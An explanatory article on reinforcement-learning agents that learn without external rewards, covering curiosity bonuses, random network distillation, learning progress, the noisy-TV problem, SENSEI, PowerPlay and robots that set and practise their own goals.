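# Agents that invent their own tasks: curiosity, play and learning without external rewards

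## What it means for an agent to invent its own tasks

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent might control a robot, a game character or a cursor. The reward is a number, and a person normally decides what earns it, such as points in a game, distance walked or a parcel placed in the right bin. Since about 1990, some researchers have built agents that receive neither a task nor a reward of this kind. These agents choose what to explore, and the more elaborate ones set their own goals, practise until they can reach them, and keep the resulting skills. The field takes much of its vocabulary, including "curiosity" and "play", from the study of children. Many of its researchers hope that an agent that has practised on its own will be quicker or better at whatever a user later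 asks it to do.

### States, actions, policy and reward

At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, such as the joint angles of a robot arm and the positions of nearby objects. It takes an action, perhaps turning each motor slightly, which leads to a new state and a reward. The agent's policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward. This total includes future rewards and is usually a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a constant no greater than 1. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less.

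*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, defines a reinforcement learning problem by five components: the states S, the actions A, the rule T that gives the probability of each next state, the distribution ρ₀ of starting states, and the reward function R. The first four describe the agent and its world, while R alone describes what the agent should achieve. Changing R therefore gives the same robot arm in the same room a different task.

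The standard theory does not specify where R comes from. Barto (2012), one of the field's founders, observed in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that the mathematics takes a reward signal as given and accepts any bounded function that assigns numbers to states. Barto counts this as a strength, because the same theory can then apply to very different problems. In practice, an engineer has to supply the reward. Nothing in a room marks a ball in a box as worth 1 and a ball on the floor as worth 0, so the engineer has to write that rule and the code that detects the ball, then start over for the next task. A hand-written reward can also be too rare to learn from. A robot arm that begins with random movements may never drop a ball into a box by luck, and until it does, every policy it tries scores 0, so it cannot tell which ones are better.

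Without the reward function R, four components remain, which Colas and colleagues call a reward-free decision process. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later overview, frames the problem the same way. A reinforcement learning algorithm cannot run on these four components alone because it would have nothing to maximise. "Without external rewards" therefore means the agent must produce its own reward while it learns.

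### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

An external reward is a score that designers or users attach to an outcome they want. An internal reward is a score the agent computes from its own experience. One example is prediction error, the size of the gap between what the agent expected and what happened. Another is learning progress, which is how fast that error shrinks, or how fast the agent's success rate changes, with practice. In most papers, the terms are "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" reward.

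The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from psychology, where they describe whether someone does an activity for its own sake or for a separate outcome, not where the motive is located. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, use the example of a child doing homework. A child who works to avoid punishment by the parents has an external and extrinsic motive. A child who works to get a dream job years later has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework serves a separate outcome. Only the child who enjoys the maths is intrinsically motivated. Similarly, a robot that scores itself on its battery level computes the score internally, but the score depends on what the battery reading means. A score based on surprise works on any sensor, whatever the sensor measures. This second kind of score is the one that matters for self-directed learning.

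Barto doubts that anyone can draw a clean line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. In an animal, every reward signal arises inside the nervous system, including the one that follows a pat on the head. Barto instead describes a continuum from activities like eating, which has a short and obvious link to survival and reproduction, to activities like play, whose link is long and uncertain. The line is also hard to draw for artificial agents, because a person wrote the formula for surprise. The designer specifies what makes an outcome interesting instead of specifying the outcome itself, and so keeps some control over the agent, though less.

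An engineer who wants a robot arm to put a ball in a box might add a bonus for surprise so that the arm tries more things. The arm then maximises the external reward plus the bonus. The task is still the engineer's, and curiosity helps the arm find a reward that random movement would miss. Colas and colleagues note that researchers often use prediction-based rewards in this way.

The engineer could instead remove the external reward and leave only the bonus. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* describes internal rewards used both ways, added to a task reward and on their own. With only the bonus, the arm has no task and learns to go wherever the bonus is high. It also has no goals in the ordinary sense, because it never chooses an outcome, aims for it and finds out whether it got there.

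An agent that chooses its own goals picks an outcome, such as "ball in the box", tries to achieve it, and scores the attempt itself. A few minutes later it may choose "ball against the wall" instead. Colas and colleagues call such agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". Oudeyer and Kaplan had already distinguished knowledge-based motivation, in which an agent compares its predictions with what happens, from competence-based motivation, in which it compares the goals it sets itself with how close it came to reaching them.

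Whether an agent counts as setting its own goals can depend on how it is described. Agent57, a game-playing program from 2020, chooses at the start of each training episode how heavily to weigh internal against external reward. Its designers presented this as a way to shape rewards and did not mention goals. Colas and colleagues argue that the chosen weighting can be treated as a goal, which makes Agent57 autotelic. This fits their definition, but choosing a weighting is very different from a child deciding to build a tower. With any particular system, it helps to ask what the agent supplied and what came from its designers.

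### A goal, a test of success, and one policy for many goals

A self-set task is a goal together with a test of success, both chosen by the agent. Colas and colleagues write the pair as g = (z_g, R_g). Here z_g is a compact description of the goal, such as a set of coordinates, an image or a sentence, and R_g is a function that measures whether, or how nearly, the agent has reached it. If z_g is a target position for the ball, R_g can return 1 when the ball lies within three centimetres of the target and 0 otherwise. If z_g is the sentence "put the ball in the box", R_g has to be a classifier that takes the scene as input and outputs whether the ball is in the box.

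The test for whether a goal has been reached deserves as much attention as the goal. Without one, an agent cannot distinguish useful practice from random activity. If the test is faulty, the agent will record many skills it has not learned.

To pursue many goals, the agent needs a policy that takes the current goal into account. A goal-conditioned policy is a single policy that takes the state and the goal as inputs and outputs an action. With the ball and the box in the same places, it pushes left for one goal and right for another. Colas and colleagues trace the idea of one agent with many goals to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. Early versions kept a separate policy for each goal. In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues trained one network for all the goals and found that it could generalise to new ones. This matters for an agent that invents its own tasks, because it will keep meeting goals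 it has never tried.

In this literature, a skill is a goal plus the policy's way of reaching it. More loosely, it is any reusable way of acting that reliably produces a particular effect. A neural network stores its skills in its weights, while agents built on language models may store theirs as code or written notes.

### Once round the loop

In this made-up example, a robot arm is in a room with a ball, a box and a television that changes channel at random. Nobody has given the arm a task. The steps below follow the general algorithm in the survey by Colas and colleagues, but the numbers are invented.

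The arm's sensors show the ball on the floor to the left of the box. The part of the agent that proposes goals picks "ball touching the box". The goal-conditioned policy swings the arm, which hits the ball too hard and sends it past the box to the wall. The success test compares the ball's final position with the goal and returns 0.

The agent stores the failed attempt step by step, recording each state, the action taken and the state that followed. Although the ball didn't reach the box, the attempt shows how to get it to the wall, so the agent relabels a copy with the goal "ball against the wall" and learns from it as a success. Researchers call this hindsight learning, and Colas and colleagues credit it with dramatically increasing how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience. The agent then draws a batch of stored steps, scores them with its own tests, and adjusts its policy.

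The agent then has to choose its next goal. Suppose that after a few hundred attempts the arm can touch the ball every time, so there is little left to learn from that goal. "Ball touching the box" has gone from one success in ten to four in ten. "Television shows a blue screen" still succeeds occasionally by luck, as often as it did on the first day. An agent that prefers goals on which it is improving will go back to the ball and the box. An agent that only seeks surprise may turn to the television and stay there, because the next channel never gets easier to predict. This is the noisy-TV problem, and much of the design work in the field is an attempt to avoid it.

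Every system built so far invents its own tasks only to a degree. Colas and colleagues list four things an agent could learn besides the policy itself: how to describe goals, which goals are possible, which to pick next, and how to recognise success. Simple autotelic agents learn only which goal to pick, from a set of goals and success tests that their designers wrote. More advanced ones learn more of the four. According to *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), agents built on language models can write a whole goal in ordinary words, but their implementation and the instructions in the prompt always constrain what they come up with.

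### From Berlyne to language models

The idea began as an objection to the psychologist Clark Hull's theory, from the 1940s, that all animal behaviour serves to reduce bodily needs such as hunger, directly or through learned associations. Barto recounts findings that did not fit this theory. Under some conditions hungry rats explored an unfamiliar space before eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. In 1950, Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without being offered food.

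Karl Groos wrote in 1901 that people at play want to be "the producers of effects", and Barto recognises the same principle in Jean Piaget's theory of child development. Robert White argued in 1959 for a general drive towards competence, meaning effective dealings with the environment. From the 1950s on, Daniel Berlyne asked what makes a thing interesting. He named novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity, with a preference for intermediate amounts. The later distinction in machine learning between rewards for knowledge and rewards for competence closely resembles the difference between Berlyne's and White's ideas.

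Jürgen Schmidhuber dates the first version of his curiosity algorithm to 1990 (Schmidhuber, 2010). It was a controller that earned reward in proportion to the errors of its own predictive model. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) points out that in a partly random world, such a controller keeps returning to the parts that no model can learn. The 1991 design instead rewarded improvement in the reliability of the model's predictions. In a simulated world of 100 states, some random and some predictable, the model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. The world was tiny and random exploration is an undemanding baseline, but the paper set out the problem and one remedy decades before the large experiments. The formula also allowed for external reward, "if there is any", so the same program could run with or without a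 task.

In the 2000s, researchers moved this work onto robots. Developmental robotics tries to build machines that acquire skills gradually, as infants do. Kaplan and Oudeyer, in *Intrinsically motivated machines*, described robots that explore with no predefined task. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, introduced Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, a mechanism that steers a robot towards situations where its predictions are improving.

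The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used the word "autotelic" for activities that people such as painters, rock climbers and surgeons do for their own sake, and found that becoming absorbed in them depends on a match between challenge and skill. In 2004, Steels applied this idea to artificial agents in *The Architecture of Flow*. His agents track their own skill, lower the challenge when it is too hard, raise it when it becomes easy, and occasionally vary their settings to avoid getting stuck. By 2020, when Colas and colleagues published their survey, the emphasis had moved from regulating difficulty to generating goals.

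Language models have since made goals easy to generate and changed how experiments are run. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports on agents that have memory and a channel to an operator but no assigned task. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen copies of an AI coding assistant on a simulated island for thirty hours each. No reward function drives these agents during the run, and what they learn accumulates in text files.

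### What the evidence has to settle

One question is how such agents behave when nobody tells them what to do, and whether they keep finding new things or start repeating themselves. Another is how closely their behaviour resembles an infant's play, beyond the fact that the same words are used for both. A more practical question is whether self-taught skills help with user-given tasks, meaning tasks that a person specifies after the free-play phase. Colas and colleagues consider this a useful measurement but warn against making it the explicit aim, since human skill discovery does not target any specific future task either. That is a fair point about children, but a user who has paid for an agent's training will still want to know whether it helps with their tasks.

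A proof shows what must be true of every agent that meets its assumptions. A controlled experiment shows whether one component, such as a curiosity bonus, changed the result in the setting tested. Infant studies show what children do and sometimes what prompts it, but not that a machine does it for the same reason. Observing an agent left alone shows that a behaviour can occur, but seldom why.

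## Experiments in which curiosity is the only reward

When an agent receives both a game score and a curiosity bonus, it is hard to tell which one produced its behaviour. Some researchers therefore train the agent on the curiosity bonus alone. They may still record the game score to measure the agent, but the agent never receives it. Ignoring external rewards can also have a practical benefit. Oudeyer (2018) argues in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that when these rewards are rare or misleading, an agent may do better by ignoring them and building up a varied set of skills.

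### Three formulas for curiosity

A reward for prediction error draws an agent to new places, because errors tend to be largest where it has spent the least time. But when the agent has to predict camera images, it can also earn reward from movement that doesn't affect it. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where every leaf will be in the next image, so the agent keeps earning reward for as long as it watches.

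Their remedy is to predict a summary of the image that leaves out the leaves:

1. An encoder, written φ, turns the image sₜ into a short list of numbers, φ(sₜ). In their experiments the list had 288 numbers.
2. An inverse model takes the lists for two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. The encoder trains together with this model, so it learns to keep whatever helps to identify the action. The leaves don't help.
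3. A forward model takes φ(sₜ) and the action, and predicts the next list, φ̂(sₜ₊₁).
4. The reward is the forward model's error, rₜ = (η/2)‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖². To compute it, the agent squares the difference between each predicted number and the real one, adds up the squares and multiplies by a constant, η/2.

Random network distillation (RND) rewards an agent for finding unfamiliar images, without predicting the future. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) show the current image x to two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network f̂ trains on the images the agent has seen to reproduce the target's output. The reward is the remaining error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar image,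 even though the target's output has no meaning.

The same paper lists four reasons a prediction can fail. The agent may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack information or be too simple, or the training may have gone badly. Only a lack of examples is a good reason to explore. RND removes randomness and model limits as causes of error, because the target always gives the same output for the same image and the predictor can copy it.

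Learning progress needs a way to compare errors over time. Schmidhuber's 1991 design used a separate network to estimate how reliable the model's predictions were before and after each new experience. A single experience can mislead, so Oudeyer and colleagues compared averages in their 2007 algorithm:

LP = ē(t − 15) − ē(t)

Here ē(t) is the average error over roughly the last 25 experiences of one kind, and ē(t − 15) is the same average 15 experiences earlier. LP is positive while predictions are improving.

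The algorithm compares the robot's prediction errors only with earlier errors in the same kind of situation. If a robot's error is 0.7 when it tries to grip things and 0.1 when it watches a still object, its overall error drops each time it switches from gripping to watching. A reward based on overall error would therefore increase even though the robot had only changed activity. To avoid this, the algorithm divides all possible situations into regions, each with its own predictor and record of errors. It starts with one region and splits any region that collects too many examples, choosing the split that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible.

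### A wall, a ball and a television

In a hypothetical experiment, an agent can watch a blank wall, a ball or a noisy television, and tries to predict what each will do next. Its prediction error is always 0 for the wall, falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over thirty attempts for the ball, and stays at 0.9 for the television.

| Internal reward | Wall | Ball | Television | Object chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
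| Prediction error on raw images | 0 | 0.8, falling to 0.2 | 0.9 | Television, permanently |
| Prediction error in learned features, television outside the agent's control | 0 | 0.8, falling to 0.2 | About 0 | Ball |
| Prediction error in learned features, agent can change the channel | 0 | 0.8, falling to 0.2 | 0.9 | Television |
| RND, television with ten fixed pictures | 0 | 0.8, falling to 0.2 | 0.9, falling to about 0 | Television, then ball |
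| RND, television showing fresh static | 0 | 0.8, falling to 0.2 | 0.9 | Television |
| Learning progress, total over thirty attempts | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Ball, until its error stops falling |

When the reward is raw prediction error, practice makes the problem worse, because the ball becomes less rewarding as the agent masters it while the television stays just as rewarding.

With learned features, the result depends on whether the agent can change the channel on the television. If the television changes by itself, the screen doesn't help the encoder infer the agent's last action, so training doesn't lead the encoder to represent it. If the agent can change the channel, a new picture is good evidence that it did so. The encoder then represents the picture, so the features again include something unpredictable.

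RND's errors measure unfamiliarity, not how badly an agent predicts the future, and the table gives both kinds of error the same starting values only for comparison. Ten fixed pictures soon become familiar, but static stays unfamiliar because it never repeats. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports this failure in a simulated grid where some cells produced random pixels. When RND received those pixels as input, every visit to a noisy cell looked new, and the agent got stuck on the noise just as an agent rewarded for raw prediction error does.

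When the reward is learning progress, the agent earns 0 from both the wall and the television, although their errors are at opposite ends of the scale. The ball's error falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the thirty attempts, so the agent earns 0.6 in total, or 0.02 per attempt. Once the error settles at 0.2, the ball gives no more reward, and the agent has a reason to look elsewhere. The agent has to try each object a few times before it can tell how much reward the object gives.

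### What curious agents did in games

Pathak and colleagues removed all external reward from two games. In a Doom map of nine rooms, the curious agent often crossed the map in one episode, reaching rooms more than 250 steps away by the best route. An agent that moved at random often got stuck against a wall. In Super Mario Bros., the curious agent covered more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. A pit 38% of the way through the level stopped it. Clearing the pit takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and an agent that always falls in gets no sign that there is anything on the other side.

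A year later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran the same kind of agent in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a simulated four-legged robot, a juggling task and two-player Pong. The agents earned reward only for prediction error. The researchers also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal what the designers want. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, an agent can score well by trying only to stay alive. With the signal hidden, the agent sees death only as a return to the opening scene.

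Agents raised their scores in most of the Atari games without ever seeing those scores. Agents using features from an inverse model scored higher than random play in 75% of the games, and agents using an untrained random encoder did so in 70%. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment. In Mario, an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The four-legged robot developed something like a walk. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the game software broke down and began cycling through background colours.

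The study explains the rising scores partly by how people design games. A player who does well in Mario sees new scenery. In Breakout, breaking a brick scores points and also leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. Dying sends the agent back to scenes it has already learned to predict, so a curious agent avoids it. This is a convincing account of Breakout, but the study did not test it by building a game in which progress leads to familiar scenes. The account does fit two failures, Atlantis and Ice Hockey, where curious agents could score worse than random play. The study attributes such cases to scores that have little to do with exploration, or to agents that explored badly.

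This limits what the scores can show about curiosity in general. Random play is easy to beat, and a game's score depends on a human judgement about which events are worth counting, so an agent could explore a game thoroughly and score nothing. The researchers had this problem in two experiments. When one learner played both sides of Pong, the score was meaningless, so they measured the length of rallies instead. Distance along a track was also a poor measure for the robot, which was free to walk in any direction. Warehouses aren't arranged so that doing the next useful job also means seeing something new, so good results in games don't show whether the same reward would lead to useful behaviour there.

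Burda and colleagues trained agents to play Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with long gaps between rewards, using RND as the only reward. The agents consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21. In the best setting, four of five runs reached 6,700 points at their peak, above the average human score of 4,753. But although the agents explored consistently, they did not consistently score that well. They had to pick up keys and open doors to see new rooms, and once those actions became routine, nothing encouraged them to continue.

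Curiosity can also weaken a skill it helped produce. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on Mario's first level, then ran it unchanged on the third, where it travelled an average distance of 319. After more training on the third level, still with curiosity as its only reward, the average fell to 97.5. The agent had reached an obstacle it could not pass and already knew everything leading up to it. Its reward fell almost to zero, which left it little to learn from, and its policy slowly deteriorated. The researchers compare this to boredom. Stopping the training at the right time could therefore matter to someone who hopes to use the agent's skills later.

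### How randomness traps a curious agent

The noisy-TV problem remains even with a perfect predictor, because a model with the exact odds still cannot predict which picture will come next. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyzes a display with four possible labels. One common measure of surprise is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the model gave to the label that appeared. If all four labels are equally likely, every look earns a reward of 2 bits, even after the agent has nothing left to learn. The analysis shows that the preference for the display persists as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Giving more weight to future rewards therefore does not help, because the display will be just as noisy in the future.

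With a bonus based on counting, by contrast, the reward for random labels fades, though slowly. In the same example, a label the agent has seen N times earns it a reward of 1/√(N + 1), which drops to 0.1 after 99 sightings.

Burda and colleagues saw no sign of the problem in the games of their large-scale study, so they tried to provoke it in a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 in the last room. An agent with only that external reward never found the reward. With curiosity added, the agent usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, both with random features and with features from an inverse model. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training, and the goal reward may have helped them.

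Randomness in a game's controls can trap a curious agent just as the television does. In the RND experiments of Burda and colleagues, the game software sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. The researchers compared RND with a version of the same agent that predicted the next observation. In Montezuma's Revenge, the second agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It could not predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway, so it kept making prediction errors there, and these errors were its curiosity reward. Both agents also received the game's own reward, but the second still kept returning to the doorway and averaged 400 points, against 8,152 for RND.

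When parts of an environment are random, a curious agent can learn less than one that moves at random. *Curiosity-Critic* used a grid with some noisy cells, where the aim was to learn an accurate model of the predictable ones. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error spent so much time on the noisy cells that its model's error levelled off between 5.5 and 5.9, while an agent that moved at random got its error down to about 2.3.

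### Robots that followed learning progress

Oudeyer and colleagues had tested the alternative more than a decade earlier, first on a simulated robot with two wheels and a toy that reacted to sound. The robot tried to predict its distance from the toy, which reacted differently to three ranges of sound frequencies. The robot had no information about these ranges. One made the toy move at random, so the robot could never predict the distance. Another made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. The third made the toy stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot set its wheels.

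The robot began by trying everything. After about 250 actions it concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump to it, which were the easiest to predict. Once it had learned to predict their effect, it moved on to the sounds that stopped the toy. It rarely made the sounds that caused random movement. Over 100 runs, it learned to predict the effect of the stopping sounds about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that chose actions at random, and ended with a slightly lower error. It was slower at the start because it spent its early time on the easier sounds.

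The Playground Experiment moved the algorithm to a real robot, a Sony AIBO dog on a baby's play mat. The dog could turn its head, bash with a leg, or crouch and bite. Three sensors detected whether it saw a tagged object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. It chose roughly one action per second, usually the one with the highest expected learning progress, and received no reward for biting or bashing anything. A run took nearly a day.

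In the run that the paper describes in detail, the dog started with random actions and then spent a while just looking around. Next it bit in all directions, whether or not anything was there, and then bashed in the same way. After that it looked closely around one object. It then began to bite the toy it could bite, and finally to bash the toy it could knock about. Each stage appears as a peak in the share of actions spent on one activity.

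A single run could be a fluke, so the researchers recorded several thousand of the robot dog's actions, built a simulation from them and ran it 200 times. The full sequence, in which the robot looks first and performs each action clumsily before succeeding at it, occurred in 34% of runs. Every run included a period of repeated successful biting, and 78% included one of successful bashing. In most runs the robot concentrated on biting before bashing, but in some the order was reversed.

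The experiment shows that ordered stages can arise without a programmed timetable, though the engineers still had a good deal of influence over the order. They supplied the three movements and made some harder than others. Looking has two adjustable settings, biting adds a third, and bashing adds its own angle and strength. The stages follow that order of difficulty. The engineers also made every object return to rest between actions, so the dog did not have to learn about lasting consequences. All 200 simulated runs used learning progress as the reward, so they show how reliably it produces stages, but not whether another reward would also produce them.

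### Progress against noise since 2025

Learning progress was hard to use with large neural networks. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it. The difficulty is partly that the measure is noisy. If the average error on the television drifts from 0.92 to 0.88 by chance, the agent appears to have made progress even though nothing has changed. *Curiosity-Critic* finds that a 1991 version of the reward, which estimates improvement from a single sample, rewards noise in this way and can do worse than random exploration. This qualifies the tenfold speed-up that Schmidhuber reported in 1991. *Curiosity-Critic* proposes rewarding improvement in the model's cumulative prediction error instead.

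Hou, An and Du (2025) offer another solution in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. Their agent uses a model to predict the next observation and a second network to predict how large an error the previous version of that model would have made. The reward is this predicted error minus the current model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. When the agent watches a television showing random noise, the second network learns to predict a large error and the model makes one, so the reward is about zero. They also proved, under assumptions about the noise and the model, that the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. If the agent used a single sample of the old error instead of an average, the reward could turn negative while the model was still learning.

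The first experiment compared a predictable pair of images with an unpredictable one. An image of the digit 0 always led to the same image, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The new reward fell to zero for both pairs after about 150 training steps. A rival method that tries to subtract the noise took about 400 steps and gave the random pair a higher reward in the meantime. A method that rewards difference from recently seen images gave the random pair a higher reward throughout.

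In a 3D maze with 2,176 reachable positions and no external reward, the learning-progress agent visited about 1,348 positions on average across one quiet version and two noisy ones. This was 7.6% more than the next best method. In the quiet version, a reward for novelty did slightly better than learning progress.

Another test used a car that had to build up speed to climb out of a valley. In the noisy version, one of the agent's actions froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. There were also three external rewards at random places. The table shows the share of possible positions and speeds that each agent reached.

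| Internal reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |

The disagreement method trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. When the outcome is pure noise, the models gradually settle on the same average guess, so the reward shrinks. With noise present, learning progress led disagreement by six points, but that lead is uncertain because there were only five runs and learning progress's results varied widely. The learned-feature reward's drop from 90.9% to 12.8% is much clearer, and is expected from the television example, since the agent caused the noise by its own action. Without noise, learning progress did worse than both disagreement and the learned-feature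 reward, so its protection against randomness was a disadvantage there.

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) resists noise without measuring progress. It learns which states tend to follow one another in time and derives its reward from that. Its agent covered every position in a 256-by-256 grid that included a noisy region. This suggests that agents can avoid getting stuck on the noisy television without being rewarded for reducing error, although one grid is limited evidence. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses a different problem, RND's inconsistent bonuses. It draws the target's output from a normal distribution, which lets researchers analyse how the reward shrinks.

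*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) defines computational curiosity by four ingredients: a model that makes predictions, updates to that model during the interaction, a reward based on the system's improvement, and actions chosen in response to that reward. On a strict reading, agents that simply seek their own errors, like those in the large-scale study of 2018, lack the third ingredient.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

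An agent can ignore noise and still spend its time on things that no person would care about. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot at a desk, which could learn a lot by hitting the desktop at different speeds, whereas a person would try the drawer. A new agent can't know that drawers are interesting until it has opened one.

*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) notes that curiosity can fully replace external reward in simpler settings such as Atari, but finds it insufficient for its own, more complicated games. The agent's reward for reaching a screen is 1 minus that screen's similarity to the closest one it has stored, so unfamiliar screens earn more. The researchers repeat the training with different settings and keep the stretches of play that earn the most. These regularly reveal a game mechanic that their main agent did not know about or could not use reliably.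 Curiosity thus helps find useful examples that another agent can learn from.

SENSEI uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to judge what is interesting. An agent driven by disagreement among its models first explores and collects images. The researchers then show GPT-4 pairs of these images, with a short description of the environment, and ask which image in each pair is more interesting. A smaller network learns from those choices to score how interesting any image is. The agent can then explore without consulting GPT-4.

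During exploration, the agent earns this interest score plus a bonus for disagreement among its models. The bonus has little weight until the interest score passes a threshold, and more weight after that. In a dungeon game, the agent therefore heads for a key, then tries actions whose results it cannot yet predict, such as picking the key up. If it moves somewhere uninteresting, the bonus loses weight and the agent is again guided mainly by the interest score.

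Sancaktar and colleagues tested this in the dungeon game and on a simulated robot arm at a desk. The interest score peaked at events such as picking up a key or opening a drawer. The agent interacted with objects more than Plan2Explore, an established method that relies on disagreement alone. This is an improvement for users who want a robot to learn about drawers before anyone assigns it a task.

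SENSEI's result is weaker evidence about curiosity itself. GPT-4 learned its preferences from material that people made, and a human expert can supply the description of the environment. The dungeon test counted interactions with objects that matter for the game's task, and a person, or a model trained on human material, would pick out much the same objects as interesting. Human taste influenced the Atari experiments through the design of the games and their scores, but in SENSEI it also shapes the reward, so the result cannot show that an agent would have found the drawer interesting by itself.

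## Experiments with agents that set, practise and check their own goals

A robot that only seeks surprise stops exploring a drawer once it can predict what the drawer will do, even if it can't open it reliably. If the robot can also set itself the goal of opening the drawer, it can keep practising until it usually succeeds. A program can easily generate goals as target positions or sentences, but most are useless for practice because the robot can already reach them or has no chance of doing so. Much of the research is about finding goals that are difficult but achievable.

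### PowerPlay and the simplest unsolved problem

Most problem-solving software receives a task and searches for a solution. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a program that searches for both at once. Each candidate is a pair, made up of a new task and a change to the solver, which is the program or neural network that carries out the tasks. PowerPlay accepts the first pair it finds that meets three conditions:

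1. The current solver fails the new task.
2. The changed solver succeeds at it.
3. The changed solver still succeeds at every earlier task in the collection.

The first condition rules out tasks that are too easy, and the second rules out impossible ones. The third guards against forgetting, since neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one. After each success the search starts again, so the collection keeps growing. A new task can also be to do an old one with less time or memory.

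Schmidhuber argues that searching for a task as well as its solution can be faster than searching for a solution alone, because the program can pick an easy task. "Simplest" means taking the least total time to invent the task, solve it and confirm that the old skills still work. One version of the search runs in rounds. In round m, a candidate L bits long may run for at most 2^(m − L) steps, so in round 10 a 3-bit candidate gets 128 steps and a 9-bit candidate gets 2. If every candidate fails, the limits double in round 11.

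*First Experiments with PowerPlay* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) began with a small network that labelled each point in a square as 0 or 1. PowerPlay invented each task by picking a point and requiring the network to give it the opposite label. A straight boundary between the 0s and the 1s was enough for the first few tasks, but it began to bend as the easy tasks ran out. The simple tasks came first even though nobody had ranked them by difficulty.

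The second experiment used a larger network that moved a small window around a photograph of the city of Lugano. The network received 25 brightness readings from the window and could shift it in four directions. In one run, PowerPlay solved 340 tasks that it had set itself. Of these, 67 were new sequences of movements, up to 27 steps long, and learning them took eight hours on an ordinary PC. The other 273 made the network simpler or more economical. The network had 1,120 connections and typically used about 600 of them for a task. On average, a new skill changed only 2.9 connections, although the search could try changing up to 15. Small changes tend to disturb fewer old skills, so PowerPlay can confirm them sooner.

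The skills were less impressive than the reported figures. Each new task began as a set of numbers fed to the network. If the network ran past a time limit without halting, PowerPlay altered it until it halted, then recorded its internal state at that point as the right answer. The window did not have to find anything in the photograph. The run is good evidence that a system can keep adding tasks without losing old ones, but it is little evidence of whether the tasks were worth learning. Srivastava and colleagues set the system no tasks of their own, and left later work to test whether the practice would help with any.

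Schmidhuber anticipated the worry that such a system would invent trivial tasks for ever, solving each with an unused part of the network. He answers that the network eventually runs out of unused parts. New skills then have to share parts with old ones, and shared parts tend to solve many easy tasks that the system never practised. He concedes that always taking the easiest step may delay harder and more valuable ones, and that self-made tasks could even slow down the search for solutions to some user-given tasks.

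### Robots that practise where they are improving

PowerPlay tests each change against all its earlier tasks, which is quick in software but slow on a robot that needs seconds for each movement. Goal exploration avoids most of that testing by keeping a record of every attempt. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of the method on a real robot arm and in two simulations.

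The robot arm faced two joysticks. The right one controlled a smaller robot that could knock a tennis ball around an arena, and the left one controlled nothing. A fast ball lit a ring of lights, and a ball that hit the edge of the arena made a sound. The software tracked 15 objects, 8 of which the arm could not affect, and had no information about which were tools. In the first simulation, a two-dimensional arm could pick up sticks and use them to drag toys that were out of reach. In the second, a Minecraft character needed a pickaxe to break the blocks between it and a cart.

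The most successful version of the agent repeated these steps:

1. It chose an object. Four times out of five it favoured objects on which it was making progress, and otherwise it chose at random.
2. It chose a random goal for that object, such as a position to move it to.
3. It searched its memory for the attempt that had come closest to this goal, and copied the movements.
4. It usually altered the movements slightly, then carried them out.
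5. It stored what had happened to every object, including those it had not been trying to move.

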